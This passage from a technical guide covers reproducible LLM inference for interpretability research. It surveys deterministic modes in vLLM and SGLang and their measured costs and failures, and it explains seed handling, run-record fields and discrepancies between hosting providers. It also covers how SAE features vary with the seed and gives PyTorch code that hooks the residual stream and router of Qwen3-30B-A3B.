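The engines have changed a lot since, and recent measurements cover larger models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) timed both engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B with four H100 GPUs. Depending on the workload, time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the default in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times the default in vLLM's. The highest figures overstate how much the kernels slow inference, because requests in those runs arrived faster than the slower mode could process them and queued up. The time for a single decode step is a better measure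 of the kernels, and in SGLang's mode it was 1.36 to 2.00 times the default on five multi-GPU setups. *Detent* proposes a rival method, so Xin, Feng and colleagues had a reason to look for cases where the existing modes do badly. *BlockLock*, which proposes another rival method, also found that vLLM's mode more than doubled the time, on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

SGLang's deterministic mode slows every request in the batch, even if only one needs it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic result, the whole server had to switch modes and speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

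Batch-invariant kernels may not have to be slow. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote its own for training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead in decode as negligible, thanks to a method that uses two kernels.

Deterministic mode's slowdown is small enough for most interpretability studies. At the rates in the first demonstration, 10,000 short responses take 7 minutes instead of a little over 4. Determinism also appears to have little effect on accuracy. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set at three levels of server load. In SGLang's default mode, the text of 790 responses and the final answers to 33 problems changed with the load. In deterministic mode nothing changed, and the model got 93.63% right, against 93.71% to 94.01% in the default mode.

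### The current modes

vLLM and SGLang have both greatly broadened their deterministic modes since 2025. The table is based on SGLang's documentation and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, which still labels the feature as beta.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, an environment variable | `--enable-deterministic-inference`, a launch flag |
| Hardware | NVIDIA cards of compute capability 8.0 or higher (A100 and later), some AMD Instinct cards, Intel XPUs | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend, each with its own choice of attention kernels |
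| Mixture-of-experts models | Tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and 120b, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and others | Launch example for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Main exceptions | Some unusual vector sizes on several GPUs | No prefix cache with the FlashInfer kernel |

Mixture-of-experts support is recent in SGLang, whose first version handled only models without experts and only one or two GPUs.

vLLM's exception concerns tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of each layer and then add up their partial results. If the data to be added is not a multiple of 16 bytes, vLLM may switch between two ways of adding it as the batch size changes. This happens when the length of the model's vectors isn't a multiple of 8 in a 16-bit format. Qwen3-30B-A3B has vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it is safe.

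SGLang's exception concerns the prefix cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier prompts so that a new prompt with the same opening can reuse them. On Blackwell, the newest NVIDIA generation in this list, SGLang may choose FlashInfer if the user does not pick an attention kernel, so a researcher who wants the prefix cache there should choose Triton explicitly.

Forward passes generally contain no atomic adds, but vLLM's default mode uses them in part of the calculation for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thread timing can therefore affect the result. In batch-invariant mode, vLLM instead adds eight fixed pieces in a fixed order, so interpretability researchers who study fine-tuned models with separate LoRA weights need this mode even if their batches never change.

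Some 8-bit formats for compressed models scale activations by a factor computed over the whole batch, as Xin and colleagues point out. The content of other requests in the batch then affects the result, even with batch-invariant kernels. The problem does not affect all 8-bit formats, since vLLM's tested models include an 8-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Tests that found failures

In the most direct test of the current modes on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues ran a request at temperature zero in a reference batch, then reran it with different requests in the batch, in a different row, or with more of its prompt cached. They compared the first 16 output log-probabilities bit by bit. The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang both passed every test on four GPUs. The default modes failed 5 of 26 tests in SGLang and 2 of 23 in vLLM, so a quick check could miss the problem.

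In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode did not always reproduce text sampled with fixed seeds. The text changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule, but stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

Earlier versions were less reliable. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, December 2025), a seminar report, tested the code that first added the feature to vLLM by sending 1,000 identical requests at a time to small models on two consumer graphics cards, an RTX 3060 and an RTX 4060. None was batch-invariant. Qwen3-0.6B gave 3 to 17 different responses per prompt, Qwen3-1.7B gave 2 to 7, and an 8-bit version of Qwen3-4B gave as many as 632. The developers had reported success with Qwen3-8B, which the seminar did not test, and the official feature did not yet support these cards.

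vLLM's developers have since extended support to cards of this class and now list Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B among the tested models. The list does not pair models with cards, so it is weak evidence that the same experiment would succeed today. Yang and colleagues' broader criticism still applies: a test with one prompt and short responses says little, because longer responses and larger batches reveal more differences.

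Another failure appeared in vLLM's own automated tests. One of them compared ordinary greedy decoding with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. With batch-invariant mode on, the two should give the same text. The test passed 20 times out of 20 on A100 cards but failed intermittently on L4 cards, where the texts split at token 32, 33 or 81. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, notes written with help from Anthropic's model Claude, traced the failure to two gaps:

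- vLLM had never replaced the kernel for the last matrix multiplication, which turns the final activation into logits.
- PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, generated its own normalisation kernels and so bypassed the batch-invariant ones.

The first gap matters for interpretability because two runs could have identical activations in every layer and still produce different logits. A permanent change to vLLM fixed it. The fix for the second gap changed only the settings of that one test, so other users could still hit the problem. vLLM has since stopped using `torch.compile` in this mode for many uncompressed models on L4-class and newer cards, which should also keep `torch.compile` from causing the failure in those cases.

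Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran a broader test in September 2026 on vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. They compared complete sets of logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, whether tokens were computed in decode or prefill, and whether the start of the prompt was cached. The table gives the number of matching pairs out of the number compared.

| Model | Deterministic mode and attention kernel | Batch | Chunks | Decode against prefill | Cached opening |
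|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
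| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

The comparison of decode with prefill matters most to anyone who generates text first and collects activations afterwards, because the second pass prefills text that the first pass decoded. In the default modes, the Llama logits matched at 53 of 384 positions in vLLM and 59 in SGLang. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched at all 384. SGLang with Triton matched at 3, because its prefill and decode use different methods of calculation. These results apply when the same engine runs both passes. A second pass in Transformers may still differ because it uses other kernels.

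Some of Gemma's failures come from its local attention, in which some layers look back only over a limited window of tokens. The engines decide whether to apply the window partly based on the length of the longest text in the batch, and that decision can change which kernel runs. vLLM's developers list a Gemma 2 model as tested but no Gemma 3 model, so their list is a better guide to whether a model will run deterministically than the existence of the switch. Qin and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models.

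Vosti is an inference engine whose scheduler and kernels have been verified with proof-checking software to give each request the same logits in any batch, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It decoded faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Batch-invariant kernels are slow because they cannot adapt to the batch, so several groups have looked for ways to keep the fast kernels.

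The simplest approach is to extend the fixed batch shape to a server. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the model always receives inputs of a repeatable shape. Most standard kernels then add numbers in the same order every time, and only split-KV and addition across GPUs need special treatment. *BlockLock* applies a similar idea in vLLM and took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than the default, averaged over eight datasets with batches of four.

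*Detent* starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine picks a kernel, or its settings, based on the number of tokens in the batch. The source code does not show whether two choices agree bit for bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 tuned settings for the expert layers agreed, while on a model with smaller attention heads, two settings of the attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Xin and colleagues therefore find the few values through which the batch affects the choice and hold them constant. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nine, three each for attention, the expert layers and the addition between GPUs. The result was batch-invariant, with a median time per output token about 11% above the default. The best constants depend on the traffic, and poorly matched ones took up to 4.17 times as long. Different constants can also produce different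 bits, so reproducing a run requires the same set.

Gond and colleagues took a different route with LLM-42, which checks tokens after generating them. With a window of four tokens, it works as follows:

1. The engine processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other requests, which gives a reliable first token, T₁.
2. It generates three more tokens, T₂, T₃ and T₄, in ordinary batches with the fast kernels.
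3. It runs all four tokens through the model again in a pass that always has the same shape. This pass gives its own versions of T₂, T₃ and T₄, plus a new token, T₅.
4. If the versions agree, the engine keeps everything, including T₅. If T₃ is the first to differ, the engine keeps T₂, takes T₃ from the checking pass, throws away T₄ and continues from there.
5. In both cases it replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, because they can differ even when the tokens agree.

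The method is efficient because flips are rare and checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one at a time. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. A longer window speeds up checking but wastes more tokens after a mismatch. In one test, the engine recomputed about 7% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46% with a window of 256. The final design therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

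LLM-42 checks only the requests that require deterministic output. In the test with 11 requests, one of which was deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for the default and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues also confirmed that the outputs were correct on Qwen3-30B-A3B with up to four GPUs, without changing any code. The prototype could not reuse cached prefixes between requests, and each check briefly paused every request on the server.

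LLM-42's advantage over SGLang has since narrowed. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a 2026 version as in the older version that LLM-42 used. They also moved LLM-42 to the newer version, where its median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times *Detent*'s when every request had to be deterministic, and 1.15 to 1.20 times when only 2% did.

LLM-42 would complicate the use of hooks because a hook would run on each token at least twice, once in the fast pass and once in the checking pass. It would also run on tokens that the engine later discards. Only the activations from the checking pass are reproducible, so the hook would have to distinguish the two passes.

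### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels make results independent of other requests, but not of the number of GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. With some ways of slicing, each GPU computes complete output values, so the order of addition stays the same. With others, each GPU computes part of every sum and the GPUs then add their parts together, so the order depends on the number of GPUs.

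Suppose one GPU adds eight partial results from first to last. Two GPUs would add the first four and the last four separately and then combine the totals, which changes the order of addition.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this by always adding results in pairs. With eight results, the kernel adds 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then adds neighbouring totals until one remains. The additions are the same whether one GPU does them all, two GPUs each take half, or four each take one pair.

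One study tested 12 configurations of Qwen3-8B, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32, on maths competition problems with fixed sampling seeds. With standard kernels, each problem produced an average of 12 different responses, one per configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and a paired scheme reduced it to exactly 1.

The figure of 7.87 fits the way the kernels work, which allows at most eight different responses. Batch size made no difference on one or two GPUs, so each of those setups gave one response. It still mattered on four and eight GPUs because the addition between GPUs was not batch-invariant, so the three batch sizes gave up to three responses on each setup.

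vLLM and SGLang now add values across GPUs in a fixed order, which is why Xin and colleagues found the engines' deterministic modes batch-invariant on four GPUs. A run on four GPUs can still differ from a run on one. Zhang and colleagues' scheme removes that difference, but it took 22% to 63% longer than standard inference on four GPUs, and they tested it only on models that don't use mixture-of-experts.

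Researchers who use several GPUs only because the model doesn't fit on one can avoid the problem with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on each GPU. Each sum then stays on one GPU, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. Transformers usually splits large models this way. A script that collects activations from Qwen3-30B-A3B on two GPUs should therefore give the same numbers on four GPUs of the same type, as long as the batches have the same shape.

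## Recording seeds, weights and software versions for one run

Deterministic kernels make a run repeatable only if the rest of the setup stays the same. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, even in batch-invariant mode, results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version. Repeating a run later therefore requires a record of the whole setup.

The table records one run of Qwen3-30B-A3B in vLLM. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 61 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

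| Field | Entry for this run | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | `Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B`, with the full commit code | The developer changed a file but kept the model's name |
| Weight checksums | A SHA-256 code for every weight file | A damaged download, or a fine-tuned copy under the original name |
| Tokeniser and chat template | Checksums of both, and whether reasoning mode was on | The same message turns into different tokens |
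| Number format and quantisation | BF16, no quantisation | The software compressed the weights while loading them |
| Engine and libraries | vLLM 0.28.0, attention kernel, and versions of PyTorch, Transformers and CUDA | An upgrade changed a kernel or a default setting |
| GPU type and driver | H100, with driver version | Another chip or driver adds numbers in a different order |
| Number of GPUs | 1 | Several GPUs split the sums between them |
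| Batch settings | Maximum requests and tokens per step, chunk size, prefix cache on or off | The engine grouped or split the tokens differently |
| Environment variables | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` and any others | A setting outside the script is missing on the second machine |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, maximum length | Two scripts relied on different defaults |
| Seed | One per request | Random draws differ |
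| Input token IDs | The full list for each request | Hidden text or a template error changed the prompt |
| Output token IDs | The full list for each response | Text that splits into different tokens the second time |

For a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can also save which experts processed each token.

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The record needs both the commit and a checksum of the weights, because the checksum does not cover the template, and the script may have loaded an older local copy instead of the files in that commit. Neither shows the number format used in the run, because software can load 16-bit files and convert them to 8 bits in memory.

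The record leaves out how Alibaba trained the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what rebuilding a model from scratch would require, including the training code, the data, the random numbers drawn and the hardware. Inference starts from the finished weights, so a checksum of those weights identifies the model without these details. The checksum does not cover anything that researchers train themselves, such as a probe.

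The sampling entry should record the settings the engine used, which may differ from those in the script. In the current vLLM code, a request that specifies no settings gets a temperature of 1.0 and stops after 16 tokens. vLLM also raises very low temperatures to a minimum value and adds stop tokens from the model's configuration file. If the server has a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words), vLLM applies it to every request that doesn't opt out.

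### Finding where two runs part

When a repeat run gives a different result, comparing the token IDs is the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If the input IDs differ, the problem is in the tokeniser, the template or added text, and there is no need to check the GPU. If they match, the next step is to find the first output token that differs.

Output tokens alone can't show how far the computed values had moved before two runs first produced different tokens. vLLM has a debugging setting, `trace_decode_token_ids`, that makes the engine output a saved list of tokens while still computing the real log-probabilities. This keeps the second run on the first run's text, so the two can be compared at every position. The second run also processes the tokens one at a time, as the original run did, unlike a second pass in Transformers.

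Large differences from the first token onwards suggest the wrong weights or number format. Tiny differences suggest rounding.

Logging can change the calculation. If a user requests log-probabilities for the prompt tokens, vLLM doesn't read the prefix cache for that request, because cached tokens would be missing from the output. It then recomputes tokens it would otherwise have read from the cache, which in the default mode can change the numerical results. A rerun should therefore request the same outputs as the original run.

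### One model name, different behaviour

The software used to run a model can greatly affect its output, even when the model is the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests that checks whether Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, calls external tools correctly. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model in vLLM 0.11.0 made 218.

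The investigation found three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that tells the chat template to open the assistant's turn. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model carried on the conversation in plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template wrote the list into the prompt as if it were text.
- vLLM's parser threw away tool calls whose labels did not follow Moonshot's exact format.

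The first two faults changed the input token IDs, so comparing those IDs with those of a correct prompt would have revealed both. The parser fault would have shown up only in the output IDs, which would have contained the calls the model wrote. The post calls token IDs the "ultimate ground truth" for such subtle problems.

Moonshot fixed the template by editing files in the model's repository. The weights did not change, so their checksums can't distinguish runs before and after the fix, but the repository commit can. After the fixes, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid. Some were for tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents by restricting the tokens the model can choose.

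Moonshot later found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong decoding settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot therefore made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in reasoning mode. This top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Moonshot also published tests for other hosts. One test uses long maths answers, because short answers can hide cache errors and damage from quantisation.

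Differences between hosts affect interpretability studies that buy text from a hosting company and then collect activations from a local copy of the model. If the host runs something different from the local copy, the activations are not the ones that produced the text.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, where each endpoint is one company's service for one model. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. In tests on those models, 40 answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

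Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick served Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4 and billed for Gemma 4's token counts. Another behaved like the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and two remain unresolved.

Another 18 endpoints matched their model but answered differently from other companies' endpoints for the same model, so a match does not mean that two hosts give equivalent results. Reasoning settings explain some of this. Of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, one on 38% of calls and three on none. Nineteen endpoints also charged for more input tokens than most others did for the same message, which suggests added text or a different template. Parikh also cites two earlier audits. In one, the answers from 11 of 31 Llama endpoints had a different distribution from those of Meta's weights.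 In the other, 44% of 75 endpoints did not use the official chat template.

Results are worse on relay platforms, which resell access to other companies' models. *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven such platforms as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of those endpoints advertised Claude models, which are expensive and not open-weight, and the other two advertised GLM-4.7.

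A developer's own service can also change while the model's name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes another that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. That fault did not affect other companies' platforms, so researchers who use a hosted model should record the provider as well as the date.

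### What a seed does

Computers usually draw random numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) show in *The Token Not Taken* how a random draw selects a token. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Placed end to end, they divide the range from 0 to 1 at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. If the generator draws 0.42, the software picks the third token, because 0.42 falls between 0.30 and 0.60. A second run with the same probabilities and draw picks the same token, so both runs start the next step with the same text, and so on to the end.

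At temperature zero, decoding involves no random sampling, so the seed has no effect. vLLM classifies a request with a temperature near zero as greedy before it checks for a seed. Logging the seed for such a run is harmless.

A seed fixes the random draws used in sampling, but the sampled tokens can still differ between runs if the logits shift. For example, if rounding moves the cumulative probability boundary between the second and third tokens from 0.3000 in one run to 0.3001 in another, a draw of 0.30005 picks the third token in the first run and the second token in the other. The chance of a different token at that position equals the distance the boundary moved, here 1 in 10,000. If the same shift occurred at every position, about 10% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one changed token.

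Rounding differences can change the token chosen by greedy decoding only where the top two tokens nearly tie, but they can change a token sampled with a fixed seed wherever the draw lands close to a boundary between tokens, even if one token is far more likely than the rest. Researchers who sample therefore need batch-invariant kernels or fixed batches as much as those who use greedy decoding.

Request order also matters when requests share one random number generator. If request B runs before request A, B gets the numbers that A would have had. Giving each request its own seed avoids this.

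### Seeds in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM has one seed for the whole engine and an optional one for each request. The engine seed now defaults to 0, so even sampled results stay the same from run to run if the engine processes the requests in the same way. In the older engine, V0, users had to set the seed themselves, as an earlier edition of vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains. An upgrade alone could therefore turn a script whose answers varied into one whose answers repeated.

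vLLM leaves the per-request seed unset by default. In batch-invariant mode, it logs a warning if a request samples without its own seed, because the result may still depend on the batch.

When vLLM runs inside a script, without a server, setting `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0` makes scheduling deterministic, so the same requests always form the same batches. This can give repeatable results without the slower batch-invariant kernels. On a server, batch-invariant mode is the only way to get repeatable results.

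When vLLM runs in the same process as the researcher's script, it applies its own seed to the random number generators in Python, NumPy and PyTorch. If the script then draws 20 random steering vectors as a baseline, every run with the default engine seed gets the same 20 vectors, so repeating the experiment provides no new evidence about random directions. Setting and logging a separate seed after vLLM has started solves the problem.

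SGLang added a per-request seed, `sampling_seed`, when LMSYS announced the deterministic mode. The seed also works without that mode, except under speculative decoding. With the mode on, a request that gives no seed gets 42, according to SGLang's documentation. A researcher who sends one prompt 100 times at temperature 1 without a seed should therefore get the same answer every time. This could be misread as high model confidence, although the researcher has only sampled one answer. Drawing 100 separate samples requires 100 different seeds.

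Xin and colleagues found that text generated with a fixed seed can still change when a batch mixes sampling rules, so it is safest to use one rule for every request on the server while the experiment runs.

### One greedy answer or many seeded ones

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, but greedy decoding returns only one response. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that testing a model this way is misleading. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the prompt was reworded. Some abilities that emerged as models grew appeared in sampled answers but not in greedy ones. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning performed worse when every line had to be the same. Rare dangerous answers appeared only after many samples.

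Greedy decoding can also misrepresent the effect of steering with hooks. Suppose a model begins its response with a tool call with probability 0.45 and otherwise answers directly. Under greedy decoding, it never calls the tool. If steering raises the probability to 0.55, it always does, so the measured rate of tool calls jumps from 0% to 100%, although the probability rose by only 10 points. A steering vector that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45 has a much larger effect, but the measured rate stays at 0%.

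Joshi and colleagues criticize deterministic inference as a whole, but their evidence is about producing a single answer. Deterministic kernels make the probabilities the same in every run, and the researcher can still sample different answers from them. Hydari and Iqbal make the general point that a random process can be repeatable. Their script loads two copies of the small model GPT-2 and samples 40 tokens from each with the same seed. In a matching software environment on a CPU, both copies should produce the same text.

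A study can run each prompt with seeds 0 to 99 and log them, which gives 100 varied answers, each of which another group can reproduce. If an answer type has a probability of 50%, the standard error with 100 answers is 5 percentage points. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1%, the chance of seeing at least one example is 63% with 100 seeds and 95% with 300. Researchers should fix the list of seeds before they see any results, since otherwise they could keep only the seeds that gave the result they wanted.

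The main objection to using 100 seeds is that it takes 100 times as much generation as one greedy run. If the question concerns a single token, reading its probability from the logits answers it without sampling.

Rounding differences are not a substitute for sampling. If rounding swapped the two continuations at the first split in the Feynman test, their probabilities must have been almost equal, so sampling at temperature 1 would have picked them about equally often. The split of 992 to 8 reflects the server's batch sizes and is a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

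Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise identity is valuable for debugging and some audits, but they want most work to aim for stable distributions, in which each answer's frequency stays the same across seeds and hardware. Logged seeds serve both purposes because one group can check a single answer exactly, and another can use new seeds and compare the frequencies.

### Seeds in sparse autoencoders

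Researchers who train their own interpretability tools have another seed to record. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, z holds the strength of each feature, σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The seed determines the random values these vectors have at the start of training.

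In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much an SAE's starting values matter by training two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feed-forward network of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both SAEs got the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

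By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many features that appeared in only one SAE were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE might have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

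Older SAEs, which use a penalty to keep most features inactive, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Agreement was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common, but they used smaller SAEs of the older type.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and the shared starting values may partly explain the good matches. Without a record of the seed, researchers could have missed that possibility.

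In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because this study compared only decoder vectors and used a different model.

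The features that rarely reappeared mattered less individually. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Together, however, the unstable features covered nearly the same set of directions in every SAE. The seed seems to affect how the SAE divides those directions into features more than which directions it finds. A claim about the whole group of directions is therefore safer than a claim about one unstable feature.

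The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on the amount of training data as well as the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

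Percentages from different studies also depend on which features the researchers include. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's test but counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

A record for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should include the seed, the data and their order, the number of tokens, the SAE's design and the checksum of the finished SAE. Hatta points out that the random numbers drawn in training also depend on how the software schedules work across machines, so the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce the SAE. Publishing the SAE's weights lets others examine the same feature without retraining. Testing whether the feature exists beyond that one SAE requires training another with a different seed.

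## Hooking the residual stream and the router of one model in PyTorch

Even a complete record of a run does not specify where in the model the researcher read the activations. Two groups can load the same weights into the same software, both report "layer 20 activations", and have different numbers, because a layer has several places to attach a hook and the software can process the same text in more than one way. The example below attaches two hooks to one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B in Transformers, one for the residual stream and one for the router.

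### Two hooks on layer 20

Hugging Face (2025) publishes the model's source file, and the code uses its component names. It is written for version 5 of Transformers.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
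    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda").eval()
layer = model.model.layers[20]
saved = {}

def save_resid(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["resid"] = h.detach().to("cpu", copy=True)

def save_router(module, args, output):
    saved["router"] = F.linear(args[0], module.weight).detach().cpu()
    saved["experts"] = output[2].detach().cpu()

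ids = tok("The key to effective reasoning is",
          return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(save_resid),
           layer.mlp.gate.register_forward_hook(save_router)]
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**ids, use_cache=False)
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
```

Python counts from 0, so `layers[20]` is the 21st of the 48 layers. Its expert block is named `mlp`, and the router inside it is named `gate`. Neither function returns anything, so the model continues with its unmodified values.

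The `finally` block removes the hooks even if the run fails. This matters in a notebook, where rerunning a cell would otherwise attach the same hook twice. A duplicate reading hook is harmless, but a steering hook would add its vector twice.

PyTorch runs a module's hooks only when code calls the module itself, as in `layer(x)`. Calling `layer.forward(x)` silently skips that layer's hooks, so Hugging Face warns against calling `forward` directly.

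For a batch of two prompts padded to six tokens each, the shapes are:

| Saved item | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `saved["resid"]` | [2, 6, 2048] | The residual stream after layer 20 |
| `saved["router"]` | [12, 128] | One routing logit per expert |
| `saved["experts"]` | [12, 8] | The numbers of the eight chosen experts |
| `out.logits` | [2, 6, 151936] | One logit per vocabulary token |

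The router's results have 12 rows because the expert block merges the batch into one list of tokens before it calls the router. Token j of prompt i is in row 6i + j, so the last token of the second prompt is in row 11. The router never receives the batch size, so it cannot restore the separate prompt dimension that Hugging Face's documentation gives for the routing logits.

The router returns the scores that the library reports as routing logits, the weights assigned to the chosen experts, and the experts' indices. The documentation is inconsistent about whether these scores are raw, so the hook computes the raw logits directly by multiplying the router's input by the router's weight matrix.

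In older versions of Transformers, the router was a plain linear layer that returned a single table of logits. `output[2]` is then the third token's 128 logits, and the hook would save them as if they were expert indices. Checking that the last dimension is 8 catches this mistake.

The source file also shows that the expert block discards the scores and uses only the weights and the expert numbers. A hook that changes the routing therefore has to replace the weights and expert numbers, because editing the returned scores has no effect on the model's output. Hooking a single expert is harder. PyTorch hooks work only at the boundaries of components, and the experts have no separate components because version 5 of Transformers stores all the experts of a layer in fused tensors, as VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* describes.

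### What "layer 20 activations" can mean

The table lists five points in one layer. The names in the middle column come from TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, and other tools have adopted many of them.

| Point | TransformerLens name | Where to hook in Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | `blocks.20.hook_resid_pre` | Input of `layers[20]` |
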